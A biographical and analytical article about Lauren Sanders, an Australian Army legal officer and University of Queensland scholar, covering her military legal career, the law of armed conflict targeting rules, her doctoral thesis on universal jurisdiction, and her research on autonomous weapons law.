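# Lauren Sanders: from Australian Army legal officer to University of Queensland scholar

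## Who is Lauren Sanders, and how was she trained?

Lauren Sanders is an Australian lawyer who specialises in the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how parties to a war may fight. These rules are also called international humanitarian law (IHL). She served in the Australian Army as a signals officer, responsible for military communications, and then as a legal officer, advising commanders. She then moved to the University of Queensland to research military law and new weapons technology.

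Lauren Sanders advised on the law of armed conflict during military operations in Afghanistan and Iraq, according to *Associate Professor Lauren Sanders CSC*, a staff page from the Australian National University (ANU) National Security College. She now writes about how that law applies when software takes over part of the work of choosing and attacking targets.

### Career outline and length of service

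Most public information about Sanders's career comes from short biographies that universities and publishers print beside her work, and these give almost no dates. She took her first degrees at the University of Queensland. She deployed with the Army to Iraq, Afghanistan and East Timor, and her service earned her a Conspicuous Service Cross. In November 2020, *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) proposed a way for states to check whether such weapons are lawful. Its author note still described her as an Army legal officer. She had just finished a doctorate at ANU on universal jurisdiction, a state's power to try certain grave crimes even when it has no link to the place, the offender or the victim.

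She then became a Senior Research Fellow at the University of Queensland's law school, a post she still held in April 2024. According to *Dr. Lauren Sanders*, published by the university's Asia-Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, she later took up a research fellowship at the centre and became an adjunct associate professor in the law school. By 2026 she also had an adjunct post at the University of Adelaide and taught civil-military relations at ANU.

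Biographies of Sanders differ on how long she served. The University of Queensland's *Dr Lauren Sanders* and *Lauren Sanders*, an author page on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), both give "twenty years as an Australian Army signals officer and legal officer". The 2026 version of the ANU page gives "two and a half decades of experience" with the Australian Defence Force (ADF), which comprises Australia's Navy, Army and Air Force. The author note to Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, falls between these accounts in date and gives "several decades", which could fit either figure.

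The two figures probably measure different things. In the Queensland and Red Cross versions, the twenty years ended when she came to the university. The same wording was in use early in her time there. It appears on the page for *Precautions in attack and coalition operations in Mosul*, an episode of Law and the Future of War, the podcast she edits, and the page's reading list runs to June 2021. The ANU figure has no end point and covers the whole ADF, not only the Army.

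Reserve service could explain the gap. The Queensland biography describes her as a reserve (part-time) legal officer. If her twenty years ended around the start of 2021, five years in the reserve would bring the total to twenty-five by 2026. It would be natural to count the two kinds of service together, because the ADF treats them as parts of one career. The head of its legal service gave evidence that permanent and reserve legal officers share a career structure, with common ranks and competency levels, according to *Legal Officer Specialist Officer Career Structure* (2013), a decision of the Defence Force Remuneration Tribunal, which sets military pay. But a year in the reserve may involve little work, since ADF Careers, the military's recruiting service, tells reserve lawyers that they can serve as little as one night a week.

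Reserve service is the most likely explanation for the difference, but this is an inference. The arithmetic fits, but none of these biographies gives the dates when she enlisted and left full-time service. Both figures are round numbers, and "twenty years" could mean nineteen or twenty-two. The count may or may not include time as an officer cadet, which can last four years. "Experience with" the ADF is also a broader phrase than service in it.

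### Degrees and staff college

Sanders completed her initial law studies and a Bachelor of Arts in Peace and Conflict Studies at the University of Queensland. Entry to the legal profession depends on the law degree, which the Australian Defence Force requires of every legal officer. Peace and conflict studies is a social science that covers why wars start, how they end and what keeps them from starting again.

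She also holds two master's degrees, though the Queensland biography doesn't say when she received them or from which universities. One is an LLM (Master of Laws) in Legal Practice, which, going by its title, trains working lawyers to advise clients, draft documents and run cases. Law schools distinguish this sort of degree from an academic one. The University of Adelaide, for instance, does not give credit towards its own LLM for most courses from a practical qualification such as a Master of Legal Practice, according to its *Military Law Program Handbook 2025* (2025). Her other master's is in a different discipline, defence and strategic studies, which covers how governments use armed force and what they hope to gain by it. Senior commanders ask for legal advice in this setting.

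She also graduated from the Australian Command and Staff College, the ADF's school for mid-career officers, which prepares them for higher command and for the staffs that plan operations. Most of its students are not lawyers, so a legal officer who attends learns to plan alongside the people who will later ask for legal advice. She was already an experienced officer by the time she did her doctorate.

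### Signals officer

The Army trains its signals officers to command soldiers. The Australian Army's *Royal Australian Corps of Signals* defines the corps's role as providing communications, information systems and electronic warfare support so that commanders can control deployed forces. According to ADF Careers' *Signals Officer*, that means planning and running secure networks over radio, fibre, microwave and satellite links, and listening to or jamming an enemy's transmissions. Signals officers have to get information to a commander quickly and intact. This is related to legal work because the legality of an attack depends on what the commander knew, or should have known, at the time.

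Australian Army signals officers now train by one of two routes. School leavers can spend three years taking a degree at the Australian Defence Force Academy, then twelve months at the Royal Military College, Duntroon, in Canberra. Direct entrants spend eighteen months at Duntroon and need no degree. Both groups then take a 25-week course at the Defence Force School of Signals, which prepares them to lead a troop in a signals unit. Sanders joined long before these rules took their current form, and her biographies do not record which route she took.

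### How the ADF trains its lawyers

A civilian lawyer's route into the Army is much shorter. ADF Careers' *Lawyer* lists three minimum requirements: a law degree, admission to practise before the Supreme Court of a state or territory, and a practising certificate or immediate eligibility for one. Successful applicants complete a 25-day officer course at Duntroon and must serve for four years. The Army also sponsors some law students through the rest of their degrees. Someone who comes to the legal branch from signals, as Sanders did, already has many months of officer training and some experience of the Army they will advise.

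The work covers military discipline, administrative law, operations, civil and commercial matters, and legal aid for service members. The branch is small. The ADF counted 156 legal officers, including reservists, in its specialist career structure, according to the 2013 tribunal decision. That structure dates from 2000 and has five legal levels. Officers move up the levels and earn more as they gain experience and complete three stages of training.

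Legal Training Module 1 is a two-week course in Sydney, after which the new officer has eighteen months to complete supervised tasks at work. Module 2 consists of short intensive courses on military justice, military operations law and military legal practice, spread over two or three years. It prepares an officer to advise at the tactical and operational levels, from a single unit up to the headquarters running a campaign. Module 3 usually takes another four years. Its three core subjects are advanced administrative, discipline and operations law, and an officer without a master's degree can add four electives to earn a Master of Laws.

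The Queensland biography credits Sanders with "numerous" graduate certificates in military law. Until about 2021 an outside university, most recently ANU, taught Module 2, and officers who finished it received a Graduate Certificate in Military Law. The Defence Force Remuneration Tribunal's *ADF Tri-Service Legal Officers Specialist Officer Career Structure* (2021) records the ADF's decision to teach the module itself and drop the certificate. Sanders was already a legal officer by then, so the old Module 2 is a plausible source for one of her certificates, but it doesn't explain why she has more than one.

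Module 3, by contrast, moved from one university to another. Adelaide Law School (2021) announced a contract to teach it in October 2021, and the courses have run at the University of Adelaide since 2022. The Department of Defence's *Statement of Work* (2024) for the contract specifies at least 35 hours of instruction over five days in each core subject, and that graduates should know enough to advise at "Competency Level 4" of the ADF's standards for its lawyers. The ADF had told the tribunal that it wanted the revised module to prepare officers better for strategic and policy roles. Generally, permanent officers go on to the full master's degree and reservists stop at the graduate certificate.

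Sanders later joined this programme as a teacher. In the 2025 handbook she teaches two electives, each a five-day course. "IHL and Disruptive Technology" covers the design and purchase of a new technology, including the manufacturer's liability, then its use in war and in enforcing the law, with apps that collect evidence of war crimes in Ukraine as an example. Students finish by assessing how a technology of their choice could lower or raise legal risk in armed conflict. "Arms Control" covers disarmament treaties, the Arms Trade Treaty and export controls, which apply away from the battlefield. Adelaide University, the University of Adelaide's successor, still offers both courses. As a reservist, Sanders also teaches at the ADF's Military Law Centre.

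### Three rules of the law of armed conflict

Operations law, a core subject in both Module 2 and Module 3, is based on a few rules about attacks. Australia's main written source for these rules is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

The first of them, distinction, requires attackers to tell fighters and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. A gun crew may shell an enemy artillery battery but not the village market down the road. The law does not demand certainty, which is rarely available in war. Sanders and Copeland cite the *Galić* case, in which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked for a "reasonable belief" that the target was lawful. How reasonable a belief is depends on what the attacker can see. They give the example of an imaginary armed drone that can recognise a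 military target to the required standard from 300 metres in clear air, but only from 30 metres through smoke or cloud. The lawyers reviewing that drone would have to restrict its use accordingly.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. An attack is forbidden if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. Demolishing an apartment block full of families to kill one sniper would break the rule. The treaty does not say how to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Sanders stresses that the calculation is neither mathematical nor linear, because the value of a strike changes with the time, the place and the state of the fighting. A bridge that matters greatly on the morning of an enemy advance may be worth almost nothing the next day. Where a system cannot weigh these factors adequately, she argues,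 its programmers or commanders may need to block it from making such strikes.

The duty to take precautions in attack requires planners and commanders to take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce harm to civilians. For example, a planner who can hit a command post equally well at midnight or at noon, when the street outside is crowded, must choose midnight. The duty also covers checking the target, choosing the weapon, warning civilians where circumstances permit, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. An attack can therefore pass the proportionality test and still break the law if an equally good option would have spared more civilians. Feasibility is difficult to judge because a platoon under fire may be unable to take precautions that a headquarters with hours to spare and a drone overhead can. Sanders discussed when a precaution counts as feasible in the podcast episode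 on the battle for Mosul.

All three rules assume that someone looks, weighs and decides. Sanders and Copeland give the example of a heavy machine gun. When a soldier fires it, telling civilians from combatants is the soldier's responsibility, so the lawyers who review the weapon before it enters service need not ask whether the gun can do so. If the same gun is mounted on a system that defends itself without a human operator, the lawyers have to ask whether the system can make that distinction.

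## What did she do as an Australian Army legal officer?

Sanders's legal work included advising on the ADF's domestic counter-terrorism operations and serving as Command Legal Officer within Special Operations Command and as an assistant Inspector-General of the ADF, according to her University of Queensland biography. She also deployed to Iraq, Afghanistan and East Timor and served on humanitarian and disaster relief operations, but the biography doesn't separate her deployments as a signals officer from those as a lawyer.

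According to the ANU National Security College page, Sanders did legal work in Afghanistan and Iraq, though she could also have made an earlier tour of either country as a signals officer. Her role in East Timor is unclear, since Australia kept troops there for most of the years between 1999 and 2013, long enough for her to have gone as either a signals officer or a legal officer. Her role in the disaster relief operations is just as uncertain.

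### Her legal posts

Special Operations Command runs the ADF's special forces, including the Special Air Service Regiment and the commandos. Its Command Legal Officer is the commander's senior lawyer. A lawyer in that kind of job typically advises on planned operations, discipline and administrative decisions about the command's people.

Counter-terrorism inside Australia falls under different law. Police lead the response, and soldiers who may have to use force normally act under a call-out order authorised by the Defence Act 1903. The law of armed conflict generally doesn't apply, so soldiers can't attack a person merely for belonging to an enemy group. They may use only force that is reasonable and necessary in the circumstances. Special forces supply the ADF's counter-terrorist assault teams, so Sanders may have given counter-terrorism advice while at Special Operations Command. However,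 her biography lists the two roles separately.

The Inspector-General of the ADF holds a statutory office outside the ordinary chain of command and checks how well military justice works. The office looks into complaints, audits how units handle discipline and inquires into deaths in service. Assistants help run the inquiries by collecting documents, questioning witnesses and writing findings. This work differs from helping a commander act within the law, as a command's lawyer does, because an inquiry officer examines what people have already done. Sanders's biographies do not name any inquiry she worked on.

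She received the Conspicuous Service Cross for her work as Command Legal Officer. Her biographies don't reproduce the official citation, but Babcock's *Case studies*, a defence contractor's interview with another recipient, quotes the criterion for the award: outstanding devotion to duty, or outstanding achievement in applying exceptional skills, judgment or dedication, "in non-warlike situations". The cross is therefore evidence of how the ADF rated Sanders's work at the command, but it provides little evidence about her part in combat operations.

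### Where the lawyer advises and the commander decides

The ADF's targeting doctrine from the middle of her career, the Australian Department of Defence's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2009), is public. It describes a planning cycle that runs from the commander's guidance to an assessment of the damage. It refers to a "six-step process" for applying the law to any target, but the details are in a separate procedures manual.

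Ian Henderson, an Air Force legal officer, has described those steps. He was the senior Australian legal officer in the coalition's air operations centre in the Middle East in 2003, according to Just Security's *Ian Scott Henderson*, and his 2009 book *The Contemporary Law of Targeting* sets out a way to assess who is legally responsible for a targeting decision. In his account, the attacker:

1. gathers information about the target and its surroundings;
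2. decides whether the target is lawful;
3. takes feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians;
4. judges whether the harm that remains is proportionate;
5. fires the weapon at the intended target;
6. watches the situation and calls off the attack if it would become unlawful.

In this invented example, an Australian commander is considering an air strike on a workshop at the edge of a town, where an armed group is building truck bombs. A bakery is across the lane, a family lives behind the bakery, and a school is two streets away.

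A drone watches the workshop for several days while intelligence staff assemble what they know. The legal officer maps the surroundings. The Australian Delegation's *International Humanitarian Law and Targeting* (2002), a paper for treaty talks in Geneva, called the result a "LOAC (law of armed conflict) profile". It records nearby population centres, schools, hospitals and fire stations, along with anything dangerous to hit, such as a dam or a fuel depot. If information is missing, the lawyer can ask for more intelligence.

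The legal officer next assesses the target itself. Under Additional Protocol I's test for objects, the workshop must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A working bomb factory passes, but the building may fail if the group left last week and took everything with it. The legal officer writes the advice in what the ADF calls a legal target appreciation. This document also covers the rules of engagement, which are the orders that limit when the force may fight, and any targeting directive from the Chief of the Defence Force. Those orders may be stricter than the law, but they can never permit a strike that the law forbids.

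The precautions depend on details of the town. The bakers start work before dawn and the family is home at night, so the small hours are a bad time to attack. Drone footage shows that the lane is emptiest at about four in the afternoon. The legal officer asks whether a smaller bomb with a delayed fuse would be enough, and a weapons specialist answers. According to the doctrine, no general rule requires guided bombs, but a particular attack may need one to be lawful. With a house this close, this attack probably does. A warning would give the group time to drive the trucks away, so the legal officer would have to advise whether the circumstances permit one.

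If the planners still expect to wreck the bakery and perhaps injure a passer-by, someone has to weigh that harm against the value of destroying the bombs. The Australian Department of Defence leaves this decision to the commander, who answers for it and should have a lawyer's advice "wherever possible". The lawyer can explain the test, question the estimate and say that the expected harm looks excessive. If that harm passes a national threshold, or the strike could have serious political effects, a higher authority must approve it, however sound the legal advice.

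Australian documents differ on how much military advantage a commander may count. When Australia ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that military advantage means the advantage expected from "the military attack considered as a whole". The 2009 doctrine reproduces that declaration in an annex, but its main text uses a much wider measure, "the whole military operation or campaign". Destroying one workshop might have little effect on that afternoon's fighting but help a campaign against truck bombs a lot, so a lawyer who uses the wider measure can find more civilian harm acceptable.

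The commander approves the strike and an aircraft takes off. Ten minutes before weapon release, a minibus stops outside the bakery and people get out. The crew must hold off because the facts behind the approval have changed. They may be able to consult a lawyer in the operations room, but they may have to rely on their briefing and on the cards they carry, which legal officers help to write.

This example allows days for planning. If a target is about to disappear, the lawyer gives a shortened version of the same advice. For some air missions with no targets identified in advance, lawyers brief the crews before take-off and don't advise on what the crews hit. Much of an operational lawyer's influence therefore comes before anyone picks a target, through drafting rules of engagement and training the people who will apply them.

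### Mosul and the two conference talks

Sanders has spoken publicly about this kind of work at least three times. Her episode of Law and the Future of War on Mosul covered feasibility, how the duty to take precautions relates to military necessity, and how both work in a coalition. Iraqi forces retook the city from the Islamic State group (ISIS) in 2017 with air support from a US-led coalition. She appeared in a personal capacity, and the published summary lists the questions but not her answers.

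Working in a coalition makes the law harder to apply because partners may have different obligations. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, though it accepts most of the protocol's targeting rules as binding custom. Even partners with identical obligations can disagree about whether a building is a military objective or whether a strike is proportionate. One partner may approve a strike at a low level while another needs its government's consent. Under the 2009 doctrine, legal officers are to find these differences early, resolve those they can and plan around the rest. An article from The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, depicts a case in which nobody has done so. With ninety seconds left to approve a strike, an Australian officer asks whether the team is working to "their standard or ours". The legal officer pauses for two seconds and answers,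 and the Australian officer authorises the strike.

In October 2017 Sanders gave an Australian perspective on "battlefield evidence and captured enemy material" at a conference in Tampa, Florida. Soldiers who search a compound may find phones, ledgers or bomb parts. Intelligence staff want to extract information from them at once, but a prosecutor may need to prove years later where each item came from and who handled it. In March 2019, at the Respecting Military Law conference in Melbourne, she compared targeting ISIS with targeting the Taliban. Her title described both as non-international armed conflicts, which usually means wars between a state and an organised armed group. Fighters in such wars often wear no uniform, so a lawyer must help work out who belongs to the enemy force. ADF doctrine allows the Chief of the Defence Force to settle some of those questions in advance in the targeting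 directive.

While still an Army lawyer, she gave two talks on operational law to specialist audiences. The University of Queensland's list of her work includes only the title, date and place of each talk, so it doesn't show what she argued.

### Do military lawyers restrain violence or authorise it?

Sanders later interviewed Craig Jones, a prominent critic of the work she had done. Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University in England, studied the lawyers who advise on American and Israeli air strikes for *The War Lawyers* (2020). He spent several years on fieldwork and interviewed more than fifty military lawyers. He accepts that they sometimes restrain violence, but argues that they also enable it, make it look legitimate and in some cases extend it.

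Lawyers interpret the rules, and Jones argues that as legal ideas passed between the United States and Israel, the range of people and things that count as lawful targets grew. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *Book Review* highlights his account of Israeli military lawyers who devised new legal categories for targeted killing. Other states disputed these categories at the time, but the United States and Britain later used them to justify their own killings. In his account, legal approval also affects opinion, because violence is more persuasive when it has been through a legal process. Karnavas's *Book Review* quotes Jones's conclusion that law "does not generally proffer an alternative to military violence". He made the same case in an interview in *Inside the Kill Chain* (Levin and Jones, 2024).

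The claim about persuasion is the weakest part. *The War Lawyers*, a more critical review in Society and Space, objects that the book has almost no examples of legal approval persuading anyone, and points out that most of the world still regards American and Israeli military action as illegitimate. This objection doesn't affect Jones's claim about wider targeting rules, which doesn't depend on public opinion.

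Practitioners tend to start from the rules. *Precision and Balance in the Contemporary Law of Targeting* (2015) predates Jones's book but represents a common view among military lawyers. It argues that much commentary on drones and recent wars gets the law wrong, and assesses an attack on five points: the target, the weapon, how the attacker carries out the strike, the expected civilian harm and the location. On this view, the law already balances military need against civilian protection, and a lawyer who approves a lawful strike is applying that balance correctly.

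The ADF's account partly matches Jones's. The Australian Delegation told the Geneva talks that targeting "complements and enhances combat operations rather than acting as a combat inhibitor", and that military necessity legally justifies attacking legitimate targets. It also maintained that the ADF takes far more care than the law requires. Practitioners therefore see helping a commander to fight lawfully as the purpose of their job, not as a hidden side effect.

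In the invented strike, the lawyer's questions helped move the attack to the afternoon, which may have saved the family. The lawyer's written advice also made the commander more confident about going ahead and would protect the commander afterwards. According to the 2009 doctrine, such records "may prevent a tragic accident being mischaracterised as a war crime". But they could be used against a commander who had ignored the advice. Whether lawyers reduce violence overall depends on what commanders would have done without them, and interviews with lawyers can't establish that. Jones's evidence also comes from two countries with their own legal positions, so it may not apply to Australia.

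In the *War Lawyers* episode of Law and the Future of War, Sanders and Jones discussed the history of operations law, how lawyers advise during targeting, and problems with the current model. The episode's summary gives Jones's thesis but not Sanders's response. Its reading list includes a *New York Times* investigation of civilian deaths in American air wars and *Humane*, Samuel Moyn's critical history of attempts to make war less cruel.

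### The manual and teaching

As a reservist, Sanders belongs to the principal writing team for the ADF's Law of Armed Conflict Manual. Such a manual turns treaties and customary law into practical guidance for commanders, and other governments and courts may read it as evidence of how Australia understands the law. The existing manual, ADDP 06.4, is from 2006 and has become dated. For example, the 2009 targeting doctrine described ratification of the treaty banning cluster munitions as a future step, but Australia joined that treaty in 2012. The ADF does not appear to have published a replacement for the manual.

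As a reservist, she also teaches people outside the legal branch. She teaches at the Military Law Centre and the Indo-Pacific Centre for Military Law. Henderson directed the Military Law Centre while he was deputy director of the Asia-Pacific Centre for Military Law, apparently the Indo-Pacific centre's earlier name. His job covered training for Australian military lawyers and commanders and for the armed forces of neighbouring countries.

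## What did her doctoral thesis argue?

Most states have laws that let their courts try at least some crimes under universal jurisdiction. In *The Enforcement of Universal Jurisdiction* (2021), Sanders argued that very few states had used this power, and that those few had used it inconsistently and often with diplomatic concerns in mind. She wanted to know what hinders prosecution once a country has passed the law and identified a suspect.

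She wrote the thesis while working full time, with Hitoshi Nasu as her main supervisor and Rob McLaughlin as her second. She submitted it for examination in December 2017 and updated it in March 2021, but apart from a few later additions, the research stops at 2017. The thesis is about 82,000 words long, excluding footnotes and annexes. The title on its title page is *Enforcement of crimes of universal jurisdiction*, but ANU's repository lists it under a different one.

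### Trying a crime with no link to it

A state normally needs some link to a crime before it can try anyone for it. The usual link is territory, so France can try a murder committed in Lyon, whoever committed it. A state may also try its own citizens for crimes they commit abroad. Many states also claim the power to try foreigners who harm their citizens overseas or threaten their security from outside, for example by forging their passports. Under universal jurisdiction, a state needs none of these links, because the crime is supposed to be grave enough to concern everyone.

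Universal jurisdiction began with pirates, who robbed ships of all nations on the high seas. Courts and treaties later extended it to war crimes, genocide, crimes against humanity and torture, but states still disagree about which crimes it covers. Sanders tabulated what governments had told the Sixth Committee, the legal committee of the UN General Assembly, and one entry includes "certain road offences".

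She defines "pure" universal jurisdiction as prosecution based only on the nature of the crime, but she isn't consistent about what this allows. In her chapter of definitions, she accepts one connection, the presence of the accused in the country, and rules out trials in the accused's absence. Later she says that a Canadian law is not "pure" because it requires the accused to be present. The inconsistency matters because her final recommendation, that every state require presence, is "pure" under the first definition but not the second. She calls this version "universal jurisdiction plus".

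According to Sanders, 163 countries had some form of universal jurisdiction in their law by 2012. Yet, excluding piracy, more than 1,000 complaints and cases between 1961 and 2010 led to only 32 trials and 24 convictions. Her footnotes credit these figures to a 2004 book, which cannot have covered the years to 2010. A 2011 article by the law professor Máximo Langer, which she cites elsewhere, is the more likely source. The low proportion of cases that reached trial is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because some countries let private citizens and campaign groups start cases, and many of those had little chance of reaching court.

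### Four tests for a prosecution

Sanders assessed her cases against four tests. One was due process, meaning whether the accused got a fair trial. She took a list of nineteen minimum guarantees from the jurist M. Cherif Bassiouni, including the rights to be present, to question witnesses and to appeal. Distance makes these harder to honour, because a court in Stuttgart can't order a witness in eastern Congo to appear.

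Choice of forum is about which country should hold the trial. Belgium, Spain and Germany all issued warrants for Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, and there is no settled rule on which country takes priority in such a case.

Her third test, harmony with international law, compares a country's criminal law with its international obligations. A killing is a war crime only if it is connected to an armed conflict, and states disagreed about whether the conflict in Iraq had spread into Syria. One country might therefore treat a killing there as a war crime, while another treated it as an ordinary murder that it had no power to try.

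Political risk covers what a government stands to lose by trying another country's citizen, and how much that influences who is put on trial. Sanders came to see this as the most serious of the four problems and the hardest to get around.

### The Eichmann trial

Her main historical case is Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps. After the war he lived in Buenos Aires under the name Ricardo Klement. Israeli agents abducted him in May 1960. A Jerusalem court tried him on fifteen counts in 1961, and Israel hanged him in 1962 after his appeal failed.

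The trial's record on due process is mixed. Eichmann chose his own lawyer, Robert Servatius, and used his right of appeal. Israel also broadcast the trial so that survivors could follow it. But agents had brought him there by force, and the court tried him under a 1950 law for acts committed before 1945. The judges answered that these acts were already crimes under international law, and that the new law only provided a court to punish them. They declined to examine the abduction, on the principle that a court may properly try a person whom the state captured wrongly. Sanders thinks they avoided the question.

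Israel chose to try Eichmann in its own courts, and its judges confirmed that choice. Sanders writes that Argentina never asked for his return, though one of her footnotes records that it did insist on this in early negotiations. Her claim that neither Argentina nor Germany had shown any intention of prosecuting him is better supported, and he would probably have died a free man if Israel had not acted.

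The third test depends on how the judges fitted the case into existing law. They compared Eichmann's crimes to piracy. The comparison is imperfect, since pirates operate where no state rules and Eichmann had worked inside states with governments and courts. So the judges relied on the gravity of the crimes instead of where they took place. Later courts adopted that reasoning, including the American judges who approved extraditing John Demjanjuk, an alleged death-camp guard, to Israel.

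As for political risk, the UN Security Council condemned the abduction, and Israel admitted in a note to Argentina that it had broken international law. Sanders says this was arguably a reparation in name only. Israel kept its prisoner and suffered little diplomatic harm, largely because no government wanted to be seen defending him.

Sanders treats the trial as the first "pure" use of universal jurisdiction, but it is an awkward example. Israel also claimed to act for the Jewish people as the victims of the crime, a claim close to a state's ordinary power to try people who harm its citizens. She concedes that this leaves some confusion about which legal basis the court relied on.

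### Belgium and Germany

Belgium's experience shows how much depends on who is accused. In 2001 it tried four Rwandans, known as the Butare Four, for war crimes that had no connection with Belgium. Hardly anyone objected, since the accused were already in the country, the crimes were terrible, the evidence was strong, and Rwanda's own government didn't mind.

The next cases involved people whose governments backed them. Belgium had issued an arrest warrant for Abdoulaye Yerodia while he was Congo's foreign minister. In 2002 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, ruled the warrant unlawful because he had immunity while in office. In 2003 complainants accused George H. W. Bush, Dick Cheney, Colin Powell and others of war crimes in the 1991 Gulf War. The United States threatened to withhold money for NATO's headquarters in Belgium unless Belgium repealed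 the law. Belgium narrowed it to cases with some link to the country. Sanders notes that the United States had shown little concern about earlier complaints against Ariel Sharon and Yasser Arafat.

Her discussion of Germany is mostly about which court should try a case. German prosecutors opened some 128 investigations over the Bosnian war, against 177 people, many of whom had lived in Germany for years. One was Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb whom police arrested for crimes at the Omarska prison camp. Germany handed him over when the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked for him, and later took him back to serve his sentence. Sanders reads this as evidence that a national court can work as a last resort, deferring to a better-placed court when one is ready to act.

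But a state can also decline a case because it is inconvenient. In 2004 four Iraqis who said they had suffered torture in American-run prisons filed a complaint in Germany against Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense. Prosecutors declined it because nobody had shown that the United States was unwilling or unable to investigate. They gave the same answer to a second complaint in 2006. In 2009, after pressure from the UN and Rwanda, Germany arrested two leaders of a Rwandan militia over crimes in Congo, and a Stuttgart court later convicted them. Sanders acknowledges that critics could see the German rules as a diplomatic excuse, and the contrast between these two cases gives that criticism some support.

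### What she proposed

Sanders did not try to write a complete code for universal jurisdiction. She borrowed from arrangements that already worked, chiefly the European arrest warrant and the agreements under which navies hand over captured pirates for trial. Her guidelines come to six proposals:

- A state could make applications to the court when another country puts one of its citizens on trial.
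- An international authority could stop a trial that breached the accused's rights under international law.
- A country could prosecute only if the states with an ordinary link to the crime were unwilling or unable to do so.
- The accused would have to be in the country already, which would end the use of universal jurisdiction to issue international arrest warrants.
- States would agree on how to share evidence, support witnesses and guarantee a fair trial.
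- An international body would settle disputes over who should prosecute.

She described the last of these in the most detail. A pre-trial chamber, perhaps at the International Criminal Court (ICC), would check a prosecution before the national trial began. Either the prosecuting state or the accused's home state could bring the matter to the chamber, and its decision would be binding. It would apply international standards of fairness without interfering in the details of each country's procedure.

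Sanders found that Pinochet's arrest in London, which many lawyers had welcomed as the end of impunity for dictators, led the countries most active in using universal jurisdiction to cut back their laws. She still thought universal jurisdiction was needed, because the ICC takes few cases and lower-ranking offenders who flee abroad will otherwise escape prosecution. She thought the greatest remaining danger was that states are not open about why they decide to prosecute.

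Sanders expected no treaty on universal jurisdiction in the near future, so she looked for solutions in existing institutions or "minor amendment" to them. But the remedy, a binding chamber at the ICC, would be a large change to that court's founding treaty. She predicted that the United States and China, two of the governments whose pressure had weakened universal jurisdiction, would resist it.

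### Are such trials selective?

Many governments object that these prosecutions are selective and intrude on other states' sovereignty. Algeria complained to the Sixth Committee of "selective, politically motivated and arbitrary" use. Cuba wanted prosecutors to get prior consent from the state where the crime took place or the accused's own state. The African Union has accused European courts of singling out African leaders. Sanders accepts much of this but adds that people make the same complaint about international criminal justice in general.

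Her guidelines address the objection about sovereignty fairly well. A home state would be able to present its position, and a foreign court would have to wait until that state had failed to act, but someone would still have to judge whether it had failed. Spanish judges faced this problem in a case about a 2002 Israeli strike in Gaza that killed the Hamas commander Salah Shehadeh and fourteen other people. Spain's courts closed the case because Israel was holding its own inquiry. To decide whether such an inquiry is genuine, a foreign judge has to assess another country's legal system, which is part of what governments object to.

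The guidelines do much less about selectivity. They could stop bad prosecutions but could not make a reluctant prosecutor pursue a strong case. Under her guidelines, the complaints against Rumsfeld would probably have failed, as they did in Germany, and the two militia leaders would still have gone to prison.

States have also used universal jurisdiction more actively since 2017 than her account of decline would suggest. She cites a contrary view from a 2015 article by Langer, who argued that universal jurisdiction was not disappearing, but that states were giving up the role of global enforcer and concentrating on denying suspects a safe haven. Later trials fit that description. In January 2022 a court in Koblenz, Germany, sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer living in the country, to life in prison for crimes against humanity. Six months later a Stockholm court gave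 the same sentence to Hamid Noury, a former Iranian prison official, for his part in the mass executions of prisoners in 1988.

When police arrested them, both men were in the country, as Sanders recommended. Her fourth test still applied after the verdicts. In 2024 Sweden sent Noury home in exchange for two Swedes held in Iran.

### Ukraine and MH17

Sanders returned to the subject after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. On 9 March she published "Accountability and Ukraine: Hurdles to prosecuting war crimes and aggression" on *Articles of War*, a blog run from the US military academy at West Point. In May she and Yvonne Breitwieser-Faria published "Atrocity crimes in Ukraine: What can Australia do?" in the *ILA Reporter*. On 18 November *The Conversation* published her "MH17 convictions pave the way for war crime prosecutions from Ukrainian invasion". The University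 of Queensland lists universal jurisdiction prosecutions among the topics she takes journalists' questions on.

The ICC can't try Russia's leaders for aggression, the crime of launching an unlawful war, because Russia never joined the court. In June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to set up a special tribunal for that crime. Other countries' courts have been some help with war crimes. Finland refused to extradite Voislav Torden, a Russian who had led a paramilitary unit in eastern Ukraine, to Ukraine, partly because of conditions in Ukrainian prisons. A Helsinki court tried him instead and sentenced him to life in prison in March 2025. Ukraine had a stronger claim to try him than Finland did, which made this the kind of forum problem Sanders had described in her thesis.

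The day before her article appeared in *The Conversation*, a Dutch court convicted three men of murdering the 298 people aboard Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. In the terms of her thesis, this was not universal jurisdiction. Most of the dead were Dutch, and Ukraine had agreed by treaty to let the Netherlands prosecute, which settled where the case would be tried. But none of the three men attended the trial, and the court could not make them serve the life sentences it imposed.

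## What has she worked on since joining the University of Queensland?

Sanders joined the University of Queensland after 27 November 2020, when her article with Damian Copeland still described her as an Army legal officer. She had probably arrived by October 2021, when she and Copeland published a post on the ICRC's blog about building the law of armed conflict into new technology for urban warfare. Her ICRC author page lists her at the university, but the page is undated, so the ICRC may have updated it later.

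### The project and who paid for it

She became a Senior Research Fellow in Law and the Future of War, a research group in the university's law school led by the academic lawyer Rain Liivoja. The group studies how law "constrains, enables or ignores technological change" in security, and focuses on autonomous military systems, according to the University of Queensland's *Law and the Future of War*.

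In March 2019 Liivoja and Jai Galliott, of the University of New South Wales in Canberra, launched a five-year, $9 million study of how to embed law and ethics in autonomous defence systems. The University of Queensland's *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019) called it the world's biggest investment in the social side of military robotics. The money came from an Australian Government technology fund, with support from the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre, which backs industry projects to build autonomous military equipment.

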